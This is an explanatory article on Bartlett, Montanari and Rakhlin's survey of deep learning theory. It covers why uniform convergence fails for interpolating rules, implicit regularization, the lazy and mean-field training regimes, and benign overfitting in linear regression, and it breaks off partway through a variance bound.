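# "Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint" (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021)

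## The survey and the puzzle it set out to explain

*Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* is a 115-page survey of what statisticians and mathematicians understood in early 2021 about why large neural networks work. Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin wrote it. Bartlett was then in statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, Montanari in electrical engineering and statistics at Stanford, and Rakhlin in brain sciences and statistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They posted the survey on the preprint server arXiv on 16 March 2021, and *Acta Numerica*, an annual volume of invited surveys, published it online on 4 August 2021 (volume 30, pages 87 to 201).

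A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means changing these weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Two findings were hard to reconcile with existing theory. First, simple training methods find near-optimal weights, even though the optimization problem looks hard. Second, trained networks predict well on new data even though they fit their training data almost perfectly, which statisticians had long treated as a warning sign.

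The survey came out of the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning, one of two teams that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation chose in 2020 for a joint programme. According to NSF, each team received $10 million over five years. The programme's page, *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning*, lists Bartlett as director and Montanari, Rakhlin, Bin Yu, Mikhail Belkin, Nathan Srebro, Emmanuel Abbé and Roman Vershynin among the members. The collaboration aimed to find the mathematical mechanisms behind deep learning's practical success, use them to explain where current methods fall short, and extend those methods to new domains. The funding period has very probably ended, since Grantome, a site that republishes grant records, gives 31 August 2025 as the end of the NSF budget period,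 and members reported on their fifth year at the *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* that September.

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), published online the same day and in the same volume as this survey, covers much of the same material more informally. It is organized around interpolation, which means fitting every training example exactly, noise included.

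### Prediction, training and overparametrization

Supervised prediction starts from examples that each pair an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, with a label $y$, which may be a category or a number. The task is to find a rule $f$ whose output $f(x)$ predicts the label well for new inputs. The usual assumption is that the training examples and future cases are independent draws from the same unknown distribution.

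A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. For numerical labels the common choice is the squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$. For categories one can count 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of $f$, or test error, is its expected loss on new data from the source. The empirical risk, or training error, is its average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(x),y),\qquad \hat L(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

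The goal is a small risk, but nobody can compute the risk because the distribution that generates the data is unknown. People therefore minimize the empirical risk and use theory to try to guarantee that the two are close.

Neural network training minimizes the empirical risk by gradient descent, which starts from random weights, computes the slope of the risk with respect to each weight, moves every weight a small step downhill, and repeats. Practitioners mostly use a stochastic version, which estimates the slope from a few random examples at each step. In a model with one weight $\theta$ that predicts $\theta x$, trained on a single example with $x=1$ and $y=3$, the loss is $(\theta-3)^2$, and its slope at $\theta=0$ is $-6$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, and keeps approaching 3.

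That loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the minimum. The empirical risk of a neural network is not convex, so gradient descent can stall in a local minimum far above the global one, and for badly chosen problems it does. But when the network is large enough, gradient descent usually reaches a training error close to zero.

"Large enough" here means overparametrized, or having more adjustable parameters than are needed to fit the training data exactly. Suppose the prediction is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and the only training example has input $(1,1)$ and label 3. Any two weights that add up to 3 fit it exactly. But on the new input $(1,0)$, the weights $(3,0)$ predict 3, while the weights $(0,3)$ predict 0. Both have zero training error, so training error can't be used to choose between them. The choice depends on the algorithm. In linear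 models like this one, an algorithm that starts from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm.

So an overparametrized model has many exact fits, some of which predict terribly, and training data usually contain errors that an exact fit will reproduce. Textbooks advised avoiding this situation, and Belkin recounts that a standard statistics reference warned that a model with zero training error will typically predict poorly. Practice already seemed not to match this advice in 1995, when the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parametrized neural networks don't overfit.

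### Uniform convergence

The classical guarantee rests on the law of large numbers. If a rule $f$ is chosen before looking at the data, its average loss over $n$ independent examples will be close to its expected loss, typically within order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Training breaks this condition because it picks $f$ for how well it does on those examples. If 1,024 rules guess at random on a training set with ten yes-or-no labels, on average one will get all ten right, and it will still be wrong half the time on new cases.

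Uniform convergence is the standard repair. Instead of asking for training error to be close to test error for one rule, it asks for this to hold for every rule in a class $\mathcal{F}$ at once, so that it no longer matters which one training selects. A typical bound, in the form Belkin gives up to constants and logarithmic terms, holds with high probability for all $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$:

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{cap}(\mathcal{F})}{n}}.$$

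Here $\mathrm{cap}(\mathcal{F})$ measures the capacity, or complexity, of the class. If every rule's training error is within $\varepsilon$ of its risk, then the rule with the lowest training error has a risk at most $2\varepsilon$ above that of the best rule in the class. Its risk is at most $\varepsilon$ above its training error. That training error is no higher than the best rule's, which is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best rule's risk.

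For yes-or-no classification, the classical measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear rules in general, the VC dimension is about the number of parameters. For networks built from the piecewise-linear units now in common use, it grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers. But the VC dimension doesn't always track the number of parameters. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recall the textbook case of sine curves with a single adjustable frequency, which have infinite VC dimension.

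CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 60,000 small images. For a network with one million weights, the right-hand side of the bound is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000/60{,}000}$, or about 4, even ignoring the layers, which would make it larger. An error rate can never exceed 1, so a bound of 4 is true but useless. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a hundred examples per weight, or 100 million images. Any guarantee of this type requires many more examples than parameters, but deep learning typically uses more parameters than examples.

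Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, based on how well the class can fit pure noise. Each training input gets a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and the complexity is the average, over many random draws, of the strongest correlation any function in the class achieves with the signs. It need not depend on the number of parameters. For linear functions with norm at most $B$ on $n$ inputs of length at most $R$, it is at most $BR/\sqrt{n}$. With $B=R=1$ and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01, however many coordinates the inputs have.

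A good bound may still be possible if a trained network, despite its huge number of weights, belongs to a much smaller class, such as one with low norm. An experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 made the simplest version of this idea hard to defend. They replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones, and ordinary networks fitted those almost perfectly too. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if ordinary training were confined to a simple class, the training error on random labels would have been high. The experiment does not exclude bounds that depend on the particular data, since a network trained on real labels could end up in a simpler class than one trained on random labels. For noisy data, the survey argues against many of those bounds as well.

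### Why the bounds fail when the data are noisy

Suppose each label is a number $y=f^*(x)+\xi$, where $f^*$ is the true relationship and $\xi$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Under squared error, the best possible rule is $f^*$, and its risk is $\sigma^2$ because no rule can predict the noise. A rule's excess risk is the amount by which its risk exceeds $\sigma^2$, and a useful theory of prediction should show that this excess shrinks as data accumulate.

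Bartlett and colleagues begin their argument by noting that the classical bounds don't use the distribution from which future inputs will be drawn. A VC bound depends on the function class and the sample size, and a Rademacher bound can also depend on the training inputs. The derivations of both bounds still work if the inputs are fixed in advance and only the labels are random. The bounds must therefore also hold in an artificial test that reuses the training inputs with fresh noise in the labels. Statisticians call this fixed design.

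Now run an interpolating rule $\hat f$ through that test. By definition $\hat f(x_i)=y_i$ at every training input, so it misses the truth there by exactly the noise: $\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)=\xi_i$. Its excess risk in the artificial test is the average of the squared misses,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\bigr)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i^2\approx\sigma^2.$$

A bound that holds in the artificial test must be at least as large as the excess risk there, which is about $\sigma^2$ for a rule that interpolates. The theory's only bound for new inputs has the same value, so it can't fall below about $\sigma^2$, however well the rule predicts on them.

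If $\sigma^2=1$ and the noise is Gaussian, the average of the squared errors will typically land between 0.86 and 1.14 with $n=100$, so the bound on excess risk is about 1. With $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the average lands between 0.9986 and 1.0014, and the bound is still about 1. Ten thousand times more data would ordinarily cut a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bound by a factor of 100, but here it only brings the bound closer to a useless value. The general formula still holds, because the capacity of a class rich enough to interpolate any noise grows with $n$.

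The real excess risk, meanwhile, can be small or large. A rule could agree with $f^*$ everywhere except for a very narrow spike at each training input, where it reaches the noisy label. Its excess risk on new inputs would be almost zero, but in the artificial test it would be 1, the same as for an interpolating rule that is badly wrong between the training points. The two rules differ only away from the training inputs, and the bounds contain no information about their behaviour there. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that "mechanisms of uniform convergence alone cannot explain good statistical performance" of methods that interpolate.

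Belkin reaches the same conclusion from a classification experiment. He and his co-workers replaced a fraction $q$ of the labels in a two-class problem with coin flips, in both the training and test data, so no rule could have an error rate below $q/2$. They fitted the corrupted data exactly with kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum of similarity scores between the new input and each training input. The fits came close to the best achievable error, even at $q=0.8$. At that noise level, a bound on the gap between test and training error has to be at least 0.4 to be correct and below 0.5 to beat guessing. Belkin knew of no general bound that tight, and he doubted there could be one, since its capacity term would somehow have to reflect the noise level in the data.

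The fixed-design argument applies to bounds that ignore the distribution of inputs. Results from just before the survey made it seem unlikely that taking the distribution into account would rescue uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2019 that uniform convergence fails in certain specific settings, and Bartlett and Long extended the negative result to a broad range of models in 2020. That same year, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy defended a smaller role for uniform convergence, in which one applies it to a better-behaved stand-in for the trained rule and accounts for the difference separately. The classical theorems are still true, but they assume that the class is simple or that the algorithm trades fit for simplicity. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note in their recent restatement of the problem, an interpolating network meets neither condition.

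This obstacle arises only when the labels are noisy. If $\sigma^2=0$, every interpolating rule agrees with $f^*$ at the training inputs, so its excess risk in the artificial test is zero. Since $f^*$ itself then fits the data exactly, the exact fit with the smallest norm has a norm no larger than that of $f^*$, however many examples there are. It stays inside a fixed ball of functions whose Rademacher complexity shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the classical theory explains good prediction even when parameters far outnumber examples. With noise, the fit must also match the errors in the labels, and the norm this requires generally keeps growing with the data. Success on a dataset with nearly clean labels is therefore much weaker evidence against the classical theory than success on a noisy one.

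### Two working hypotheses

In place of the classical account Bartlett and colleagues put forward two principles, and they present both as conjectures.

The first, tractability via overparametrization, concerns optimization. Each training example that the network must fit is a constraint, and each weight is a free variable. The conjecture is that the difficulty of the non-convex problem depends on the number of variables relative to constraints, and that with enough spare variables, exact solutions are so plentiful that gradient methods find one.

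The other conjecture, generalization via implicit regularization, is about prediction. Classical methods control complexity explicitly, for example by adding a penalty for large weights. The conjecture is that gradient methods exert similar control without a penalty, because among the many exact fits they end up at ones with special properties. Overparametrization would then make overfitting benign, meaning that the learned rule reproduces the noise in the training data but still predicts accurately. Both parts need proof, because an algorithm could favour a particular kind of solution that doesn't predict well.

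The evidence in the survey comes from settings much simpler than a working deep network, mainly linear regression, kernel methods, and networks that stay close to a linear approximation throughout training. The two conjectures match two of the three hypotheses on which the Simons Foundation says the Collaboration built its research agenda. The other was that depth, meaning many layers in sequence, gives networks richer representations by composing simple functions into complicated ones. This hypothesis concerns which functions a network can express. Bartlett and colleagues say that none of the results they review shows that depth also helps with training or with prediction on new data.

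## Which solution gradient descent finds

Training can favor some exact fits over others without any added penalty. This effect, called implicit regularization, comes from both the training algorithm and the parametrization. It is easiest to see in linear regression. If the model $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ is trained on a single example with input $x=(1,2)$ and label $y=5$, the exact fits are all the pairs $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ with $\theta_1+2\theta_2=5$, such as $(5,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(0,2.5)$.

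The squared error is $(\theta_1+2\theta_2-5)^2$, and its gradient is $2(\theta_1+2\theta_2-5)$ times the vector $(1,2)$. So every step of gradient descent moves the weights along $(1,2)$. With a step size of 0.05, they go from zero to $(0.5,1)$, then to $(0.75,1.5)$, and each step halves the residual $\theta_1+2\theta_2-5$. The weights converge to $(1,2)$, the only multiple of $(1,2)$ that fits the data.

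The same thing happens with $n$ examples, where the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\langle\theta_t,x_i\rangle-y_i\bigr)\,x_i .$$

Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero never leave the span of those inputs. The span contains only one exact fit. Any other exact fit makes the same predictions on the training inputs, so it differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to all of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, it is therefore longer, so the exact fit in the span is the minimum-norm interpolant. In the example, the other fits are $(1,2)+s(2,-1)$, with squared length $5+5s^2$. Bartlett and colleagues point out that ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the coefficients, approaches the same solution as its penalty goes to zero.

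The solution also depends on the starting point. From $(2,-1)$, gradient descent ends at $(3,1)$, because training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the data. In general, it ends at the exact fit closest to where it started.

### The parametrization changes the answer

Now we write each coefficient as a square, $\theta_1=u_1^2$ and $\theta_2=u_2^2$, and run gradient descent on the weights $u_1$ and $u_2$. By the chain rule, the slope for $u_i$ has an extra factor of $u_i$, so each weight grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Relative to its size, $u_2$ grows twice as fast as $u_1$, because the second input coordinate is twice as large. If both weights start at $\alpha$ and the steps are very small, $\theta_2/\alpha^2=(\theta_1/\alpha^2)^2$ throughout training.

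Combining this with $\theta_1+2\theta_2=5$ gives the endpoint, which is about $(1.35,1.82)$ for $\alpha=1$, $(0.16,2.42)$ for $\alpha=0.1$, and $(0.016,2.49)$ for $\alpha=0.01$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the endpoint approaches $(0,2.5)$, the nonnegative exact fit with the smallest sum of coefficients (2.5, compared with 3 for $(1,2)$). The data and the loss are the same as before, and only the way the coefficients are written has changed.

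Bartlett and colleagues take the general version from *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017). If the solution approaches a limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, and that limit fits the data exactly, then it has the smallest sum of coefficients among the nonnegative exact fits. When coefficients can have any sign, the limit instead minimizes the sum of their absolute values, called the $\ell_1$ norm, which tends to set many coefficients to zero. The matrix version amounts to a two-layer network without nonlinearities. Under extra assumptions, training it from tiny starting weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which tends to have low rank.

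*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) allows negative coefficients by writing each coefficient as a difference of two squares. All the weights start at $\alpha$, so the model starts at the zero function. In the example, $\alpha=0.01$ again leads to about $(0.016,2.49)$, but $\alpha=1$ leads to $(0.92,2.04)$ and $\alpha=10$ to $(1.00,2.00)$. So changing only the size of the starting weights moves the answer from the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. The paper proves this for linear regression in general and derives the exact penalty that training minimizes for values of $\alpha$ between the two extremes. A moderately large $\alpha$ is enough for the Euclidean solution, but getting close to the $\ell_1$ solution can require an exponentially small one.

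The choice of solution can matter a lot for prediction. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are Gaussian. Ignoring constants, the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm needs about $10\log 10{,}000\approx 92$ examples to predict well, while the one with the smallest Euclidean norm needs about 10,000.

In all these cases we can identify the norm that training minimizes, but that may not be possible in general. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) say it is unclear whether any explicit measure of complexity can summarize the effect of training.

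### Classification and the maximum margin

With labels of $+1$ or $-1$, a common choice is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\langle\theta,x\rangle})$. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some $\theta$ gets the sign of every example right. Doubling that $\theta$ always lowers the loss, so there is no finite minimizer and the weights grow forever. But the predicted labels depend only on the direction of $\theta$, and the direction does converge. The theorem, which the survey takes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, holds from any starting point if the step size is small enough:

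$$\theta_t=\hat\theta\,\log t+\rho_t,\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\bigl\{\|\theta\|_2:\ y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle\ge 1\ \text{for all } i\bigr\}.$$

The remainder $\rho_t$ grows at most like $\log\log t$, so the first term eventually dominates. The vector $\hat\theta$ defines the maximum-margin separator, which is the separating boundary through the origin that is farthest from its nearest training point.

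We can see why by giving the point $(1,2)$ the label $+1$ and adding a second point, $(6,2)$, with the same label. Here $\hat\theta=(0.2,0.4)$. At zero weights both points count equally, and the first step goes in the direction $(7,4)$. After many steps $t$, the output is about $\log t$ at $(1,2)$ and about $2\log t$ at $(6,2)$. The logistic loss has an exponential tail, so their contributions to the gradient shrink roughly like $1/t$ and $1/t^2$. After a thousand steps, $(1,2)$, which is nearer the boundary, counts for about a thousand times more than $(6,2)$, and the weights turn towards $(1,2)$.

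Gradient descent turns toward its final direction slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to that direction typically shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the remaining distance. They suggest this is one reason why predictions can keep improving after the training error has reached zero. The loss can fall faster with a different choice of step size. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that large, adaptive steps can make it arbitrarily small after about $1/\gamma^2$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the margin.

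Other algorithms reach other separators. AdaBoost, an older method that updates one coordinate at a time, converges to the maximum-margin separator for the $\ell_1$ norm if its steps are small enough. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that Adam, the most widely used optimizer in deep learning, converges to the maximum-margin separator for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute coefficient. On the two points above, gradient descent ends in the direction $(1,2)$, AdaBoost in $(0,1)$ and Adam in $(1,1)$. But on some datasets, a version of Adam that processes one example at a time ends at the same separator as gradient descent, as *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows. So a result about plain gradient descent doesn't necessarily apply to the optimizers people use.

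### The linear regime

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but for small enough changes it nearly is. Near the starting weights $\theta_0$, its first-order expansion is

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$ but can be a complicated function of $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ acts as a fixed list of features of the input, one for each weight. This model is called the neural tangent model, after *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which showed that the inner products between these features stay constant during training in a certain limit of infinitely wide layers. A network that stays close to its expansion throughout training is in the linear regime, also called lazy training, and the results on linear regression apply to it.

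Bartlett and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this under squared loss. Let $J$ be the matrix of gradients at the start of training, with one row per training example. Its smallest singular value measures how far the network's outputs move, in the least responsive combination of examples, when the weights move by one unit. The initial error, multiplied by the maximum rate at which the gradients change as the weights move, must be less than a quarter of the square of that singular value. Training can then remove all the error before the gradients change much.

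When the condition holds, the training error falls to zero exponentially fast, even though the problem is not convex. The weights move no farther from their starting values than twice the initial error divided by the smallest singular value. The network's predictions on new inputs stay close to those of the linear model trained from the same start, within a bound that also depends on the gradients. The linear model converges to the exact fit whose weights are closest to their starting values. If the network starts at the zero function, this fit is the minimum-norm interpolant of the neural tangent model.

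The condition can be checked by hand for the difference-of-squares model from earlier. With one example, $x=(1,2)$ and $y=5$, the initial error is 5, the gradients change at a rate of at most 4, and the squared singular value is $40\alpha^2$. The condition is therefore $20<10\alpha^2$, or $\alpha>1.41$. At $\alpha=10$, no weight changes by more than about 0.05, or half a percent, and training converges to the minimum-norm answer $(1,2)$. At $\alpha=0.01$, one weight grows to about 1.58 and the answer is close to $(0,2.5)$. At $\alpha=1$, the condition fails but the answer $(0.92,2.04)$ is still close to the linear answer, $(1,2)$, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

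### How many parameters the theory needs

For a real network the condition depends on its width. The survey works this out for a two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons and inputs with $d$ coordinates:

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}b_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function, and the output signs $b_j$ are fixed, half at $+1$ and half at $-1$. Gradient descent trains only the vectors $w_j$, so there are $md$ parameters. The inputs are Gaussian, and $n$ is at least $d$ but at most a fixed power of $d$. The factor $\alpha$ scales the output.

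With the standard scaling, where $\alpha$ is about 1, the theorem guarantees exponentially fast training if $md$ is well above $n^2$. For $n=10{,}000$ examples, ignoring constants, the guarantee requires well over 100 million parameters, although around 10,000 are enough to fit the data. If $d=1{,}000$, that is well over 100,000 neurons. To guarantee that the network also predicts like its linear approximation, $m$ must be well above $n^5/d^4$, or 100 million neurons, though Bartlett and colleagues don't expect that bound to be tight.

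A larger output scale relaxes these requirements. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies the squared singular value by $\alpha^2$, but the rate at which the gradients change only by $\alpha$. But a randomly started network also has an initial output of size $\alpha$, so its initial error grows and cancels the benefit. Starting the neurons in pairs with equal $w_j$ and opposite signs avoids this, because the network then starts at the zero function. With that start and a large enough $\alpha$, a constant multiple of $n\log n$ parameters suffices. The survey doesn't specify the constant, but if it were 1, $n=10{,}000$ would require about 92,000 parameters, or 92 neurons if $d=1{,}000$. The gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks like $1/\alpha$. For deeper networks, *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022)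 shows that the tangent features are well conditioned once the number of parameters is roughly proportional to $n$.

This supports the conjecture that overparametrization makes training tractable, but much of the effect comes from the scale of the model's output. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that essentially any smooth parametric model enters the linear regime if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 image network classified 89.7% of test images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7% in the linear regime. For a widened ResNet, another standard design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

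Part of that gap comes from slow optimization. The linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training data, so the comparison doesn't show how well a linearized network would predict after fitting the data exactly. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%, much better but still well below the accuracy of ordinary training.

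### The mean-field limit

Very wide networks can also train outside the linear regime. If $\alpha$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, the output becomes an average over neurons, with a factor $1/m$ in front of the sum. Suppose the network has a million neurons and training must change its output by about 1. With a factor of $1/\sqrt m=0.001$, each neuron's contribution to the sum only needs to change by 0.001 in the right direction, because the sum then changes by 1000 and the output by 1. With a factor of $1/m$, each contribution must change by about 1, however many neurons there are.

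Bartlett and colleagues show that, with standard scaling, the relative movement of the first-layer weights is at most of order $\sqrt{n/(md)}$, which goes to zero as the width $m$ grows. For $n=10{,}000$, $d=1{,}000$ and $m=100{,}000$, this is 1%. In the mean-field limit, the relative movement instead stays between orders $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $\sqrt{n/d}$, or about 0.3 and 3 for the same $n$ and $d$. The features change during training in this limit, so no fixed linear model describes the result.

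Because the network's output is an average over neurons, it depends only on how the neurons' weights are distributed. As $m$ grows, a partial differential equation describes how this distribution evolves over any fixed stretch of training, once time is sped up by a factor of $m$. Researchers have used the equation to prove that training converges to a global minimum under suitable conditions. For analytic activation functions, training can get stuck elsewhere only if the neurons' weights are concentrated on isolated points, which researchers try to rule out in their proofs. Unlike the linear theory, these results mostly don't give the number of neurons or steps required.

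The survey acknowledges that the linear theory "misses some important properties" of practical networks and cannot describe training in which the weights change substantially. It also says that the mean-field limit's smaller initialization scale is perhaps more realistic. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise says that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

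The two limits also lead to different functions. In the linear regime, training the first layer of a very wide network from the zero function gives the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm,

$$\|f\|_{\mathrm{NT}}=\inf\Bigl\{\Bigl(\int\|a(w)\|^2\rho_0(dw)\Bigr)^{1/2}:\ f(x)=\int\langle a(w),x\rangle\,\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\rho_0(dw)\Bigr\},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of the starting weights and $a(w)$ is the rescaled change in a neuron that starts at $w$. In the mean-field limit with logistic loss, the relevant quantity is a total variation norm,

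$$\|f\|_{\sigma}=\inf\Bigl\{\|\nu\|_{\mathrm{TV}}:\ f(x)=\int\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\nu(dw)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\nu$ assigns positive or negative weights to neurons, and $\|\nu\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$ adds up their absolute values. The contrast is the same as between $(1,2)$ and $(0,2.5)$. Suppose a function is the average of 10,000 neurons' outputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. If every coefficient is $+1$ or $-1$, the root-mean-square coefficient and the mean absolute coefficient are both 1. For the average to equal one neuron's output, that neuron needs a coefficient of 10,000 and the others need coefficients of zero. The mean absolute value is still 1, but the root-mean-square value is 100. Relying on a few neurons therefore increases the Euclidean norm but not the total variation norm. Functions that depend on only a few directions in the input can have a small total variation norm when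 their Euclidean norm is very large.

The total variation result comes from *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020), which proves that an infinitely wide network with a squared ReLU activation reaches the maximum-margin classifier for this norm. The proof assumes that training converges, and it gives no estimate of how long training takes. It also needs a differentiable activation, so it doesn't cover ReLU itself, though the paper's experiments suggest that the theory describes ReLU networks well too. Training only the output layer gives the maximum margin for a Euclidean norm instead. If the labels depend on a low-dimensional projection of the input, the total variation margin doesn't shrink as irrelevant coordinates are added, and the paper's bound on the test error doesn't grow. The survey's most complete results on test error are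 for the Euclidean norm, where the solution is a linear function of the labels and one can calculate its risk.

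## When a perfect fit to noisy data still predicts well

Since uniform convergence can't explain benign overfitting, in which a rule fits noisy labels and still predicts well, the survey instead calculates the risk directly for methods whose predictions have an explicit formula. In the cases that work, the fitted function is a sum of two parts:

$$\hat f(x)=\hat f_0(x)+\Delta(x).$$

The first part, $\hat f_0$, is simple and approximates the true relationship $f^*$. The second, $\Delta$, is spiky. At each training input it equals the difference between the noisy label and $\hat f_0$, but on a typical new input it is close to zero, so it adds little to the risk.

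Kernel smoothing is the simplest example. The Nadaraya–Watson method (1964) predicts with a weighted average of the training labels. The weight of each example depends on $u$, its distance from the new input divided by a bandwidth $h$. With the usual bell-shaped weights, the average smooths out the noise and doesn't match the labels. If the weight is instead $u^{-a}$ with $a>0$ for $u\le 1$ and zero beyond that, it becomes infinite at a training input, so the prediction there must equal the label.

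The resulting spikes are extremely narrow. With one input coordinate, $a=0.4$ and 100 training points within the bandwidth of a new input, the weights add up to about 167 on average. For another training point to match that total, its distance from the new input would have to be at most about three millionths of the bandwidth. So a single noisy label dominates the prediction on only about 0.03% of new inputs.

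*Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018), by Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, proves that this kind of rule can converge to $f^*$ at the best possible rate for functions of a given smoothness. The exponent $a$ must be below half the number of input coordinates, and the bandwidth must shrink at the right speed. Since the training error is zero for every bandwidth, we can't use it to judge whether we have smoothed too much or too little. In Belkin's example of noisy data around a straight line, the fit is far from optimal at most of the training points but close to optimal almost everywhere between them.

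### Where linear regression puts the noise

Minimum-norm linear regression, the exact fit that gradient descent reaches from zero, has no bandwidth to choose. Whether it separates signal from noise depends on the data. Suppose the labels are $y=\langle\theta^*,x\rangle+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the inputs have mean zero. We can rotate the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated, and sort them by variance, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\cdots$. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The excess risk is then

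$$\sum_i\lambda_i(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 ,$$

so a large error in a coefficient costs little if its coordinate barely varies. An exact fit must put the noise somewhere, and it does the least harm when spread over many weak directions.

To see when this happens, call the first $k$ directions strong and the rest the tail. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, the minimum-norm fit is $\hat\theta=X^{\mathsf T}(XX^{\mathsf T})^{-1}y$. The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ holds the inner products between training inputs, and it is the sum of a contribution from the strong directions and one from the tail. If the tail consists of very many directions of similar size, the tail parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $S=\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$. The tail's contribution is therefore close to $S$ times the identity matrix, and the strong coefficients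 become

$$\hat\theta_{\le k}\approx X_{\le k}^{\mathsf T}\bigl(X_{\le k}X_{\le k}^{\mathsf T}+S\,I\bigr)^{-1}y .$$

This is the formula for ridge regression on the strong directions with penalty $S$, even though the fitting method has no explicit penalty. *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* calls this self-induced regularization. Implicit regularization selects the minimum-norm fit from all the exact fits, while self-induced regularization comes from the tail of the data and shrinks that fit's coefficients in the strong directions. The amount of shrinkage can therefore vary greatly between datasets, even with the same algorithm.

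The approximation requires a long enough tail. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, measured its length by an effective rank,

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}} .$$

For $N$ equal tail eigenvalues, the effective rank is $N$. For tail eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\dots$, it never exceeds 2, however many there are, because the first few make up most of their sum. The cutoff $k$ is the smallest index at which the effective rank $r_k$ is at least $bn$, for a constant $b$ greater than 1. With high probability, the contribution of the tail beyond this cutoff is within constant factors of a multiple of the identity.

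### The price of fitting the noise

With this cutoff, the part of the excess risk that comes from noise, called the variance, satisfies

$$\mathrm{variance}\;\lesssim\;\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\bigr)^2}\right).$$

The first term, $k/n$, is the usual error from estimating $k$ coefficients from $n$ examples. It would be there even if we ran ordinary least squares on the strong directions alone.

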